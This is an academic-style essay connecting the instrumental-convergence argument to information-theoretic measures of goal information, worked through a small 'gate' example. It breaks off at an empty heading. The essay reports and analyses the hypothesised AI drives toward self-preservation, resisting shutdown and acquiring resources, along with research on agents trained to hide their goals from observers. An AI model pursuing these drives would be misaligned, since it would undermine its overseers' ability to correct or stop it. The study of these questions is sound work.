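# Subgoals shared across many goals: an information-theoretic approach to instrumental convergence

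## Convergent subgoals, and many goals in one environment

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it wants because it leads to a final goal. For example, one person may be saving for a house and another for a boat, but both want money. Most writers have used this claim to predict the behaviour of machines whose final goals nobody knows. If a machine can reach nearly any goal more easily while it is still running, we can expect a capable machine to try to keep running, even if we don't know its final goal.

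Information theory offers another way to identify subgoals. Van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), which Daniel Polani supervised at the University of Hertfordshire, measures how much an agent must know about its goal at each point on the way there. It treats the points where the agent needs new information about the goal as natural subgoals. Both literatures use the word "subgoal", but perhaps not in the same sense.

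### The claim and its history

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in a pair of early papers. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, named four drives that self-improvement would produce in a system: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted that November and published in a conference volume the following February, gave a longer list. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design, he argued, will tend to

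- model their own workings and improve themselves;
- make their goals explicit as a utility function, a number attached to each outcome that is higher for outcomes the system prefers;
- behave like rational economic agents;
- protect the utility function from modification, and the measurement of utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

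He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a short talk on the paper in March 2008 (transcript posted as Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that securing certain instrumental values makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a "wide range" of goals and circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. His categories are self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He avoids the word "drive",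 which suggests a felt urge. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent goal for people in present-day societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that power plays little part in these early papers. Later writers grouped survival, resources and the other subgoals under the heading of power, and some tried to prove theorems about it. One later critic, Thorstad (2026), observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's sentence infers one claim from another. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with many goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents will in fact pursue those things. The inference can fail. Money would help Thorstad with many of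 his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because robbery would damage his other goals. He mainly argues against a stronger claim, that agents will pursue such things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

On the Goal Realization side of that divide, a *convergent subgoal* will mean an intermediate state or condition that, if attained, helps with most of the final goals under consideration. "Most" is more definite than Bostrom's "wide range", but it requires specifying which goals are under consideration and how much each one counts. In Tarsney's paraphrase of the informal idea, a goal is convergent if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Whether a goal is convergent then depends on how one generates the final goals.

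### Three things convergence could mean

"Helps with most goals" still leaves room for at least three claims.

One is that the same action is best for most goals in a given situation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalize this by defining an action's optimality probability as the probability that it is optimal when the agent's rewards are drawn at random. Their opening example is a small map on which a start state has a branch to the left and a larger branch to the right that contains a copy of the left one. They prove that going right is optimal for more ways of assigning rewards than going left is. The result requires some foresight. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across the states, and the agent cares only about the very next state, left and right are equally likely to be best. Bostrom is more cautious about predicting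 specific actions. He thinks one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values but not how it will do so, since a very intelligent agent may find means that no one else has thought of.

Convergence could also be about states, meaning that the best routes to most goals pass through the same place, whatever actions lead there. The usual example is a doorway between two rooms. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, call such places bottleneck states, and Turner and colleagues cite work from 2002 on agents that find and head for them. If each action has only one possible outcome, taking the same action from the same state always leads to the same next state. But different actions can also lead to the same state, as when two people at opposite ends of a corridor reach the same door by walking in opposite directions.

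A third possibility concerns the value of being in a state. An agent in a certain state may be well placed to achieve most goals, whether or not it would have chosen to go there. Turner and colleagues' POWER measures this kind of value as a normalised average, over reward functions, of the best value attainable from a state. Thorstad's Goal Realization roughly fits here too, while his Goal Pursuit is closer to the claims about actions and routes, which describe what agents do.

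The distinctions drawn for doorways also apply to survival and resources, even though these are not locations. In the formal models, a state records everything that affects what can happen next, including what the agent owns and whether it is still functioning, so "having money" is a large set of states.

### One environment, many goals

The standard formal model of an agent acting step by step in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

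A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Written π(a|s), it gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Every policy has a value at every state, the reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Van Dijk notes that γ can be read as the probability that the agent survives to the next step. An *optimal policy* has at least as high a value as any other policy at every state. There may be many optimal policies, and mixing two of them in any proportion gives another. Van Dijk's work starts from the fact that, among policies that earn the same reward, some require the agent to take in less information than others.

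So far the agent has had one task, but an agent can have different goals in the same environment. In Van Dijk's example, someone who walks into a kitchen cannot tell from the kitchen alone whether to make tea or a sandwich, because that depends on whether they are thirsty or hungry. Van Dijk models this with a family of Markov decision processes that have the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their rewards. An index g identifies which member of the family applies. The random variable G takes the value g with probability p(g), and these probabilities form the *goal distribution*. The agent's policy now depends on both its state and its goal, so it becomes π(a|s,g). The agent's overall performance is its value averaged over goals, weighted by p(g).

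In van Dijk's experiments the goals are usually cells to reach in a grid of rooms, but the definition doesn't require this. A goal is only a label on a reward function, and the rewards might equally favour staying away from a place or having more food than before. Turner and colleagues use nearly the same setup. They start from a "rewardless" process, which has only states, actions and transitions, and then ask what holds across a distribution of reward functions. Van Dijk uses a finite list of goals, whereas Turner and colleagues allow a continuum. Both keep the environment fixed while the goal varies, so the two approaches can be compared on a single example.

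### Uncertainty in bits

Measuring how much an agent knows about its goal requires three quantities from information theory. A pack of cards can illustrate them.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a random variable X before one learns its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The suit of a card from a shuffled pack has four equally likely values, so its entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. Entropy is lower when the values are not equally likely. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the result is easy to guess.

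*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If a friend reveals the card's colour, two equally likely suits remain, so H(suit|colour) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

*Mutual information* is the difference, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the card, I(suit;colour) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, is symmetric in X and Y, and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

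Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Y,W), is the information that X and Y give about each other when W is already known. It can be larger than the unconditional mutual information. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses are independent, so their mutual information is 0. But if it is already known whether the coins match, either result determines the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

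As with the two coins, a goal and an action often carry little information about each other until the state is known. Knowing that a traveller is going to the station doesn't help much to predict whether she will turn left at the next corner, unless we also know which corner she is at. Van Dijk therefore measures the information that an action A carries about the goal G when the state S is known, I(G;A|S). He uses the term "relevant goal information" for the smallest value of this quantity that still lets the agent perform to a set standard.

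### The gate example

An environment with eleven states is enough to calculate all of this by hand. The agent begins at a start state S, where it has two actions. One takes it through a gate to a hub, H. The other takes it down a side path to an end state, Z. At the hub it has eight actions, and each leads to a different end state, E1 to E8. Every action has a certain outcome, there is no way back, and an agent that reaches an end state stays there. (Two letters do double duty. H followed by a bracket is an entropy, and H alone is the hub; S inside a formula such as I(G;A|S) is the state as a random variable, and S alone is the start.)

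The nine end states are the nine possible goals, each with probability 1/9. Under a given goal, every step that ends in the matching end state earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns nothing. The agent knows its goal from the outset; an observer who knows only the goal distribution faces an uncertainty of

H(G) = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

Suppose the goal is E3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent goes through the gate and then picks the third action, its rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., with a discounted sum of γ/(1−γ) = 9. If it takes the side path, it earns nothing. The same calculation holds for every goal from E1 to E8. For the goal Z, the side path earns 1/(1−γ) = 10 and the gate earns nothing. The optimal policy therefore passes through H for eight of the nine goals.

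All three senses of convergence give the same result in this layout. At S, the gate is the best action for eight of the nine goals. The best routes to those eight goals all pass through state H. An agent at H can still attain eight goals, while an agent at Z can attain only one.

Small changes to the layout separate them. One is to add a second gate beside the first, leading to a second hub with the same eight exits. Either gate is then an optimal choice for eight of the nine goals, and either hub is as good a place to be as before, but no goal requires the agent to visit either one in particular. Another is to keep the single gate and add a depot, four steps from S by a separate track, with a direct exit to each of the nine end states. The depot is better placed than H, since the agent can reach every goal from it, but no optimal agent starting from S ever goes there, because the direct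 routes are shorter. Thorstad's gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit can thus arise even for an agent with a single goal and no scruples, when reaching a state that would help with the goal requires a detour.

In the original example, without the extra gate or the depot, H is both the state that eight goals have in common and the state where the paths to them split. An agent at S with any of these goals can go through the gate without knowing which of the eight it has, but at H it must know which end state it is after to act well. In an environment this small, that overlap could be a coincidence. A corridor can be on the way to nearly every goal without requiring a decision, and a fork where the agent must decide can be on the way to only a few. Do the states where an agent needs information about its goal coincide with the subgoals that most goals share?

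## How much an agent must know about its goal to choose an action

In the gate example, the agent knows its goal exactly, but to choose well at the start state S it only needs to know whether the goal is Z. This is only half a bit of information, because the answer is "no" eight times out of nine, whereas the full identity of the goal carries 3.17 bits. At the hub, the agent needs 3 bits to choose among the eight exits.

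### The least information that will do

Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, turned this kind of observation into a general measure. They start from the hypothesis that evolution favours organisms that process no more information than they need, because senses and brains consume a lot of energy (the human brain uses about 20% of the body's total, by an estimate they cite). The mathematics below doesn't depend on whether processing information takes a lot of energy in real agents.

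Polani and others had already applied the idea to agents with a single goal. Their *relevant information* is the least information an agent must use about its state to perform at a given level, or the minimum of I(S;A). Van Dijk computes it for an agent in an open grid of 7 by 14 cells. To act optimally, the agent needs an average of 0.35 bits per step about its location if the goal is in a corner, and 1.19 bits if the goal is in the centre. An agent that senses nothing can still find the corner fairly quickly by moving north and west at random, but its search for the centre is a random walk.

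With many possible goals, the goal becomes a second source of information, and *relevant goal information* is the corresponding minimum:

minimise I(G;A|S) over policies π(a|s,g), subject to E[U(S,G,A)] ≥ C

Here U(s,g,a) is the utility of action a, meaning the discounted reward that an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. E[...] is an average over states, goals and actions, and C is the required level of performance. Even if the agent stores its whole goal, the measure counts only how much of the goal affects the choice of action. Van Dijk interprets this amount as a lower bound on the working memory that the agent needs for its goal.

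Without the condition on performance, the minimum would always be zero, since an agent can ignore its goal. Using a lot of information about the goal doesn't guarantee success either. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a similar result for the information that an agent's whole path carries about its goal. Rewiring the environment so that each goal's behaviour leads to a different goal's outcome leaves that information unchanged but reduces the chance of success to zero. In the gate example, an agent that always took the exit next to the right one would still use 3 bits at the hub but would never earn anything.

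The number of available actions limits how much information about its goal an agent can use in a single step. With four actions, the limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even if the agent has a million possible goals.

### Deriving the policy

To find the policy that reaches the minimum, van Dijk and colleagues replace the condition on performance with a price. They minimise

Λ = I(G;A|S) − β E[U(S,G,A)]

where β ≥ 0 sets how much utility counts against information. A higher β corresponds to a stricter performance requirement. The calculation is simplest with natural logarithms, which give information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Written out, the information term is

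I(G;A|S) = Σ p(s,g) π(a|s,g) ln [π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)]

where p(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g) is the probability of action a in state s, averaged over goals. The next step is to differentiate Λ with respect to a single probability, π(a|s,g). Changing that probability also changes the average p(a|s), but the extra terms this produces cancel. Action probabilities must also sum to 1 for each state and goal, which adds a constant λ(s,g). Setting the derivative to zero gives

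p(s,g) [ln (π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)) − β U(s,g,a)] + λ(s,g) = 0

and solving for the policy gives

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) exp(β U(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g)

where Z(s,g), which has nothing to do with the end state Z, is the sum of the numerator over all actions. So the agent starts from what it does on average in this state, whatever its goal, and shifts probability towards the actions that are better for its present goal. The size of the shift depends on β.

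In his thesis, van Dijk prints this last formula with a minus sign in the exponent. That must be a slip, because the derivative just above it leads to a plus sign, and an earlier chapter has a plus sign in the formula for a single goal. With a minus sign, the agent would favour the worst actions, and would do so more strongly as utility was given more weight. *A space of goals* (2021), a later paper from Polani's group, writes out the single-goal objective in full, including the terms that make the probabilities sum to 1, and more utility lowers the quantity to be minimised there too.

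The confusion may come from an older problem with nearly the same form. In Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, the task is to compress a message as far as possible while keeping the average error, or distortion, below a limit. The solution to that problem does have a minus sign, because distortion is bad. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, equate distortion with negative utility, so the two minus signs cancel and utility has a plus sign.

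The formula doesn't give the policy directly, because p(a|s) on the right-hand side is itself an average of the policy. The standard way to solve the compression problem, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, is to guess and then update the two sides in turn. Distortions are fixed in advance, however, while the utility of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. The derivation above ignores this by treating U as a constant. The algorithm makes up for it by recalculating the utilities as it goes:

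1. Start with every action equally likely for every goal, and all utilities at zero.
2. Average the policy over goals to get p(a|s).
3. Multiply p(a|s) by exp(βU) for each goal and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. This is the new policy.
4. Recalculate the utilities from the rewards and the policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither the policy nor the utilities change noticeably.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm provably converges to the best solution of the compression problem. Van Dijk says there is no such proof once the utilities also change, though he finds convergence is good in practice.

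As β grows without limit, the algorithm looks for an optimal policy that uses as little goal information as possible. As β approaches zero, the agent stops using information about its goal. Van Dijk points out that its policy in this limit is the best of those that use no goal information, whereas at exactly zero any of them would do.

### What the grid worlds showed

Van Dijk's main test environment is a grid of connected rooms in which an agent can move north, east, south or west. Every cell is equally likely to be the goal, and each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent arrives. Specifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, which corresponds to about 675 cells. An agent that always takes a shortest path needs only 1.06 bits of goal information per step on average. Most of this gap exists because choosing among four actions requires at most 2 bits. The rest arises because the agent often has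 no reason to use all four.

The 2010 paper uses a similar world with six rooms, where the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and γ is 0.9. By varying β, van Dijk and colleagues traced the best utility attainable at each level of goal information. The agent could get close to 90% of the maximum with half the information that optimal behaviour requires, and the remaining performance required the other half. This result would be easier to interpret if we knew how well an agent does in that world with no goal information, because such an agent can already do quite well. At S in the gate example, always choosing the gate is right for 89% of goals.

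These averages hide large differences between states. In the six-room world, the agent needs the most goal information near the middle, where its goal could be in any direction. Far from the middle, nearly all goals lie in the same direction, so the agent only has to check for exceptions. Next to a wall it needs less because fewer moves are useful. In a doorway only two moves are useful, so it needs at most 1 bit, and often less than it needs in the cells on either side. The information needed has local peaks in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, especially where routes between different doorways cross. Van Dijk and colleagues call these places crossing points, and note that the agent's paths tend to run from one peak to another.

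Relevant goal information is high where the right action differs a lot from goal to goal. Doorways often score low, even though many routes share them, so the measure doesn't identify shared subgoals by itself. It also doesn't show whether the agent is using the same fact about its goal as on the previous step, so van Dijk and colleagues go on to define new goal information.

One assumption behind the numbers is that sensing carries no penalty. When van Dijk penalized information about the state as well as about the goal, he found that an agent performing below the optimum could trade one for the other. If it knew more precisely where it was, it could manage with a vaguer idea of where it was going. At optimal performance it could not make this trade, and the relative sizes of the penalties made no difference.

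The other assumption concerns how often the agent is in each state. Van Dijk and Polani explain that the original method for relevant information fixes these frequencies in advance, usually by making all states equally likely, although an agent's actions affect where it goes. A similar choice about goals matters at the hub, where the agent needs 3 bits if only the eight goals whose agents arrive count, but 2.67 bits if all nine goals have equal weight at every state. Theectra goal lowers the figure because an agent with goal Z has already failed at the hub and might as well do whatever the others do on average. The method also considers one step at a time, so it can miss a policy that uses more information now to save some later. Van Dijk and Polani address this, for information about the state, by adding the information that the agent expects to need on later steps, much as a value function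 adds later rewards. Such an agent might prefer a well-trodden path to a dense forest that requires constant attention.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Relevant goal information measures how far the agent's behaviour under each goal departs from its average behaviour across goals, p(a|s). The agent can use less of this information only by acting more alike under different goals, which is a form of convergence.

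*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes p(a|s) as the agent's "habit", what it would do in a state without knowing its goal. *InfoBot* (2019), which applies a related idea to neural networks, calls the corresponding term a default policy. The habit is an average over goals, so an action that suits many goals has a high probability under it. The agent can then choose that action using little information about its goal, which raises the action's probability further.

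Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals. One lies due north and the other to the north-east, so north and east are equally good first moves towards the second. If the agent tosses a coin between them when it has the second goal, it uses 0.31 bits of information about its goal. Always going north uses none and gets it there just as soon. Of the two equally good moves, minimising information therefore selects the one that the goals have in common.

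The same thing happens on a larger scale in van Dijk's grid of rooms. He compared two policies that both follow shortest paths, one that chooses at random among the optimal moves and one that uses as little goal information as possible. His map of how often the agent visited each cell showed that the second policy produced a lattice of preferred paths, where the agent was often in a straight line with one or more doorways. Van Dijk calls this "ritualised behaviour". The rewards don't favour those lines over other shortest paths, so the pattern comes from the information limit.

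But similar behaviour doesn't always mean a shared state. In the variant of the gate example with two identical gates, each leading to its own hub with the same eight exits, an agent could use the first gate for E1 to E4 and the second for E5 to E8, which would take 1.39 bits at S. Using the first gate for all eight goals takes only 0.50 bits. Tossing a coin between the gates for each goal takes the same amount, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the goal. The information limit makes the probabilities of actions alike across goals, so it rules out dividing the goals between the gates, but it doesn't favour an agent that always visits the first hub over one that visits each hub half the time.

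### The choice at S

The original gate example has no ties to break, so an agent can save information only by giving up some reward. The choice at S is simple enough to solve exactly. Let the right path have utility 1 and the wrong path utility 0. These utilities leave out discounting and the later choice at the hub, and they set the scale for β.

Let q be the probability that the agent takes the side path, averaged over all nine goals. According to the formula, an agent with goal Z takes the side path with probability

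q e^β / (q e^β + 1 − q)

and an agent with any other goal takes it with probability

q / (q + (1 − q) e^β)

The average of these, with weights 1/9 and 8/9, must equal q. Two solutions are q = 0, where the agent takes the gate for every goal, and q = 1, where it takes the side path for every goal and is right only one time in nine. The other is

q = (e^β − 8) / (9(e^β − 1))

which is positive only if e^β is greater than 8, or β is greater than ln 8, about 2.08. At any positive β below that, an agent that minimises Λ goes through the gate even when its goal is Z.

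The threshold follows from the algorithm's update rule. When q is very small, one more round of updating gives agents with goal Z a probability of about q e^β of taking the side path, and agents with other goals a probability of about q/e^β. The new average is therefore about q(e^β + 8/e^β)/9. This is smaller than q when e^β is between 1 and 8, so q falls toward zero over repeated rounds. When e^β is above 8, the new average is larger than q, so q stays above zero. At e^β = 20, starting from q = 0.5, the successive values of q are 0.148, 0.094, 0.080 and 0.074, and they settle at 0.070.

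| e^β | Side path if the goal is Z | Side path for each other goal | Gate, over all goals | Average utility | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.889 | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 0.909 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.4% | 93.0% | 0.952 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.1% | 89.7% | 0.990 | 0.293 |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 88.9% | 1 | 0.349 |

The last row shows optimal play, in which the agent still goes through the gate for eight of the nine goals. This convergence follows from the layout and the goal distribution, so it would hold even for an agent with unlimited memory. At e^β = 20, the agent goes through the gate 93.0% of the time, so the information limit adds about four percentage points. Below the threshold, the agent uses the gate for all nine goals, and the information limit adds eleven points.

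A convergent subgoal is supposed to help with most goals, and the gate helps with E1 to E8. The added convergence comes from an agent with goal Z, which takes the gate even though it doesn't help, because the extra reward from distinguishing its own case from the usual one is too small to justify the information needed. This is the reverse of Thorstad's objection to Bostrom, which was that something could help with a goal without an agent pursuing it. In van Dijk's grid, by contrast, the information limit adds ritualised paths without any loss of reward.

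How much the limit adds depends on how unusual a goal is. If the odds against needing the side path are n to 1, the threshold is ln n. With 99 equally likely goals behind the gate instead of eight, an agent with goal Z would ignore its goal up to β = 4.6. If Z had a probability of one half, the threshold would be zero, and the agent would take some account of its goal at any positive β. Similarly, no exit at the hub is more popular than the others, so an agent favours the right exit at any positive β.

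### Least commitment and goal concealment

Van Dijk and colleagues interpret this behaviour in two ways. One relates it to *least-commitment planning*, in which a planner puts off decisions until it has to make them. An agent that uses little goal information prefers actions that are good for many goals, so each action rules out few of them. If the goal changed on the way, the agent's actions so far would have a good chance of being right for the new goal too. On this reading, the peaks at crossing points are places where the agent can't put off the decision any longer. Delay can be dangerous, as when a driver turns at the last moment at high speed, but van Dijk and colleagues assume that the reward function already accounts for such risks, so an optimal agent doesn't take them.

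Another variant of the gate example supports this reading. Suppose S has a second gate, which leads to a hub with exits only to E1, E2, E3 and E4. An agent with goal E2 could use either gate without losing time, but it uses less goal information if it goes through the first, as agents with the other seven goals behind that gate do. If its goal then changes to E7, it is still on course.

This works as long as β is high enough that the agent still acts optimally for its own goal. When β is below the threshold in the original example, an agent with goal Z goes through the gate and can't return. It can still reach eight other goals, but it can no longer reach Z. "Keeping options open" is a misleading description of that choice, because the agent has preserved the options that agents like it usually want.

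Mutual information is symmetric, so I(G;A|S) also measures how much an observer who sees the agent's state and action learns about its goal. An agent that uses little information about its goal therefore reveals little about it. Van Dijk and colleagues use this to explain the crossing points. When the agent is between two rooms, the observer can't tell which one it is heading for, but its next move rules out every possible goal in the room it turns away from.

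Strouse and colleagues trained an agent, Alice, to either share or hide her goal. Alice knows the goal, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. She was trained to maximise her reward plus a multiple of I(A;G|S), the information her action gives about the goal in a given state. The multiple was positive if Bob was a friend and negative if he was a rival. Alice trained alone, without a model of Bob. In two simple games, Bob earned more after Alice had learned to share her goal, and less after she had learned to hide it. If the information is zero, no observer can guess the goal from her actions better than chance. If it is positive, Bob may still fail to use it, so the measure is an upper limit on what he can learn.

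At S, an observer of an optimal agent starts with 3.17 bits of uncertainty about its goal. If the agent takes the gate, 3 bits remain, and if it takes the side path, none do. Below the threshold, the observer learns nothing at S. But each goal has its own end state, so an agent that always reaches its goal can delay revealing it but can't avoid revealing it. An observer who watches the whole path of an optimal agent will therefore always learn the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the information in the complete path *goal revelation*. It reaches its maximum, which is 3.17 bits in this example, whenever each goal leads with certainty to a different outcome.

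## States at which new information about the goal is needed

An agent that uses one bit of goal information on each of ten steps may be using ten different facts about its goal, or the same fact ten times. Relevant goal information has the same value in both cases. Van Dijk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a foraging bee. At first, the bee only has to consider which patch it is heading for. Once it arrives, the choice between patches no longer matters, and the bee has to consider the individual food sources there.

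### New and discarded goal information

*New goal information* is goal information that the present action requires and that earlier actions did not already use. In van Dijk's thesis, its value at a state s is

I(G; A_t | past, s)

where A_t is the action at time t and "past" means every state and action up to that point. This is the amount that the action reveals about the goal to someone who knows the present state and has watched the whole run so far. If the past already settles what the agent will do next, the value is zero.

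*Discarded goal information* is goal information that earlier actions used and the present action no longer needs:

I(G; past | A_t, s)

Discarded goal information is the amount that the run so far reveals about the goal beyond what the present state and action reveal. Van Dijk pictures an agent that keeps a complete description of its goal in a permanent store and the parts it is using in a small working memory. New goal information is what the agent has to load into working memory, and discarded goal information is what it could unload.

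Suppose a woman is walking to a station. She wants to go either along the river or through the market, and then take a train either north or south. All four combinations are equally likely, so her goal has an entropy of 2 bits. The river path and the market path meet at a square halfway, separate again, and meet at the station. Her state is her location.

| Place | Goal information needed now (bits) | Goal information in the past | Information in the past about this action | New | Discarded |
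|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Station | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

She needs one bit at each of the three places. At the square she uses the same bit as at the start, because someone who likes the river will take the river path again. At the station she needs to know which train to take, and her taste in paths no longer helps.

The last two columns follow from the three before them. Once the goal and the state are known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the action, because the policy depends only on the state and the goal. The goal and the past together therefore give exactly I(G;A_t|s) bits about the action. Counting the past first and the goal second must give the same total, so

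new = I(G;A_t|s) − I(A_t;past|s)

and a similar argument gives

discarded = I(G;past|s) − I(A_t;past|s).

New goal information can therefore never exceed the relevant goal information at the same state. Both equations subtract the same term, which measures how well the past predicts the present action. When that term is small, the agent may take in a lot of new goal information and discard a lot of old goal information at the same time, if the present action needs goal information and the past contains some. Van Dijk expects such transitions where the agent's policy does not depend on its past experience, especially at states that link separate, well-connected areas.

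The amount of discarded information also depends on what the state includes. If the river path muddied the walker's boots and her state included the mud, the state would reveal which path she had taken. The discarded information at the station would then be zero, even though her choice of train would be just as independent of which path she preferred.

The 2010 paper by van Dijk and colleagues uses a slightly different definition, which conditions on past actions and the present state but not on past states. In a grid world this usually makes no difference, because the agent's path can be reconstructed from its present cell and past moves if it never walked into a wall, and an agent on a shortest path never does. The definitions can differ when actions have uncertain outcomes. Knowing that a traveller turned left, for example, may reveal little about her destination if we don't know which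 corner she was at. The 2010 paper also measures only new information, and van Dijk added discarded information in the thesis.

### Estimating the two quantities from sampled runs

An agent can have an enormous number of possible pasts, so van Dijk estimates both quantities from a sample of runs. The method follows the beliefs of an imaginary observer who knows the agent's policy but not its goal:

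1. Draw a goal at random and let the agent act on it. The observer begins by considering all goals equally likely.
2. At each step, record the entropy of the observer's belief before the agent acts.
3. After the agent takes action a in state s, multiply the probability of each goal g by π(a|s,g), the probability that an agent with that goal would have done the same. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
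4. Record the entropy of the new belief. The fall in entropy is one sample of the new goal information at s.
5. Repeat over many runs and average the samples for each state.

The observer doesn't need to update its belief about the goal again when the agent reaches its next state. The environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the goal is, so the next state adds no information about the goal beyond what the action gave.

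At S in the gate example, going through the gate reduces the observer's uncertainty from 3.17 bits to 3, and taking the side path reduces it to zero, so the average fall is

8/9 × 0.170 + 1/9 × 3.170 = 0.503 bits.

Most samples at S are therefore small, with an occasional large one. A state where a few goals require an unusual action needs many runs for a reliable estimate.

Discarded goal information compares an observer who has watched the run from the beginning with one who has seen only the present state and action. The second observer's belief about the goal is the average of the first observer's beliefs over all runs in which the agent took that action in that state. Discarded goal information is the entropy of this average belief minus the average entropy of the first observer's beliefs.

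Van Dijk's printed entropy formulas for this procedure sum log p(g) over the goals without multiplying each term by p(g). This must be another slip, because for eight equally likely goals they would give 24 bits instead of 3.

### A fixed total to spend

New goal information has a property that relevant goal information lacks: over a whole run, it adds up to a fixed total. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. If we make two observations, the information they carry together is what the first carries plus what the second adds when we already know the first. Applied to a run of states S₀, S₁, ... and actions A₀, A₁, ..., the rule gives

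I(G; run) = I(G; S₀) + Σ I(G; A_t | past, S_t) + Σ I(G; S_{t+1} | past, S_t, A_t)

The first term on the right is zero if the starting state does not depend on the goal. The last sum is zero if the transitions do not depend on the goal, which is true by definition in van Dijk's family of Markov decision processes. What remains is

Σ I(G; A_t | past, S_t) = I(G; run) ≤ H(G)

The new goal information over a run adds up to all the information the run reveals about the goal, which can't exceed the goal's entropy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' goal revelation is the same total. Deriving this requires both past states and past actions, so the result applies to the definition in the thesis, but to the 2010 definition only where past states can be worked out from the actions.

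Each term in the sum is an average over the states where the agent might be. A state's contribution is therefore its new goal information multiplied by the probability that the agent is there, added up over time. In the gate example, every agent passes through S, where the new information is 0.503 bits. Eight out of nine reach the hub H, where it is 3 bits. The total is

0.503 + 8/9 × 3 = 0.503 + 2.667 = 3.17 bits,

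which is the whole entropy of the goal. The end states contribute nothing, because the agent has no more decisions to make.

Relevant goal information has no such limit, because it includes the same fact again at every step where the agent uses it. In van Dijk's large grid of rooms, an optimal agent uses an average of 1.06 bits per step. Over 20 steps at that rate, it would use about 21 bits, of which at most 9.4 could be new.

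If each goal has its own end state, an agent that always reaches its goal can change where it uses information about the goal, but not the total amount it uses. For example, in the variant with two gates and two hubs, an agent that divides the eight goals between the gates needs more information at S and less at the hubs.

| Case | Contribution of S (bits) | Contribution of the hub or hubs | Total | H(G) |
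|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, optimal agent | 0.503 | 2.667 | 3.170 | 3.170 |
| Two gates, with four goals assigned to each | 1.392 | 1.778 | 3.170 | 3.170 |
| Original example, but the agent takes the gate even for Z | 0 | 2.667 | 2.667 | 3.170 |
| Original example, but Z has probability ½ | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the third row, the agent picks the right exit at the hub if its goal is one of E1 to E8 and a random exit if it is Z. The total is less than H(G) because an observer can't tell from the run whether the goal was Z. The fourth row has the same layout as the first, but Z has half of the probability and E1 to E8 share the other half equally, so S accounts for 40% of the total instead of 16%. The amount of new information at a state therefore depends on the policy and the goal distribution as well as the layout.

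If the agent's starting point depended on its goal, its actions would provide less of the information about that goal. For example, if agents with goal Z started somewhere other than S, an observer would learn half a bit from the starting point alone and the remaining 2.67 bits from the actions.

The fixed total also assumes that the agent remembers everything it has used. A fact that the agent loads, unloads and then needs again counts as new only once, so new goal information is a lower limit on how much an agent with a small working memory has to load.

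### Doorways and crossing points

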